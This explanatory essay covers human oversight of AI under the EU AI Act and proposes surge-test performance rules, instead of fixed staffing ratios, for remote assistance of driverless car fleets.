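Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. Another article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

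Supervisors' ability and awareness are much harder to inspect than their number. The duty concerning awareness of over-reliance is the least convincing, since a supervisor can know that people tend to trust automated systems too much and still accept a wrong output. Tests with planted errors would be better evidence of whether supervisors catch mistakes.

The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to driverless cars or civil drones, which have their own EU safety laws, and the Act excludes military systems.

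Rules for military systems are at an earlier stage. Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

### A maximum wait, tested under a surge

A performance rule could require a company to answer a car within a set time and let the company decide how. The rule has to cover bad days as well as ordinary ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a year, 60 of them during one power cut. If it must respond within 20 minutes in 90% of cases, it can be late for all 60, respond on time to the rest, and still pass with 94%.

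A surge test avoids this. In a simulation with the company's own agents and software, the regulator could make 300 of 3,000 cars request help at once, on top of the usual traffic, and require the company to clear the backlog within 2 minutes. With the figures from the earlier calculation (98 ordinary requests a minute and 30 seconds per answer), the company would have to answer 496 requests in that time, which takes 124 agents, or one for every 24 cars.

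A company with 70 agents could hire 54 more, or it could improve its software so that no more than 84 of the 300 cars needed help, which is the most extra work that 70 agents could clear in 2 minutes. A fixed staffing ratio would require the same number of agents for those cars even if the software improved.

A limit on waiting time also creates a danger, because the easiest way to shorten the queue is to have cars request help less often. That is an improvement if the cars have become better at handling traffic lights that are out, but if the company has only set them to tolerate more uncertainty before requesting help, the test rewards confident errors. The simulation therefore needs to include situations in which a car should request help, and the regulator has to count how many cars drive on without doing so.

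Agents under time pressure may also answer carelessly. The test should include questions with known answers, such as whether a school bus has its signals on, and score accuracy along with speed. The company would have to repeat the test after a major software update or a large increase in its fleet.

Enforcing a performance rule requires a regulator with engineers, access to the company's systems and the power to act on a failed test. A regulator with only inspectors may improve safety more by enforcing a crude staffing ratio. It could set the ratio as a temporary minimum and let a company go below it after passing the surge test. That would also give companies a reason to disclose how often their cars send requests for help.
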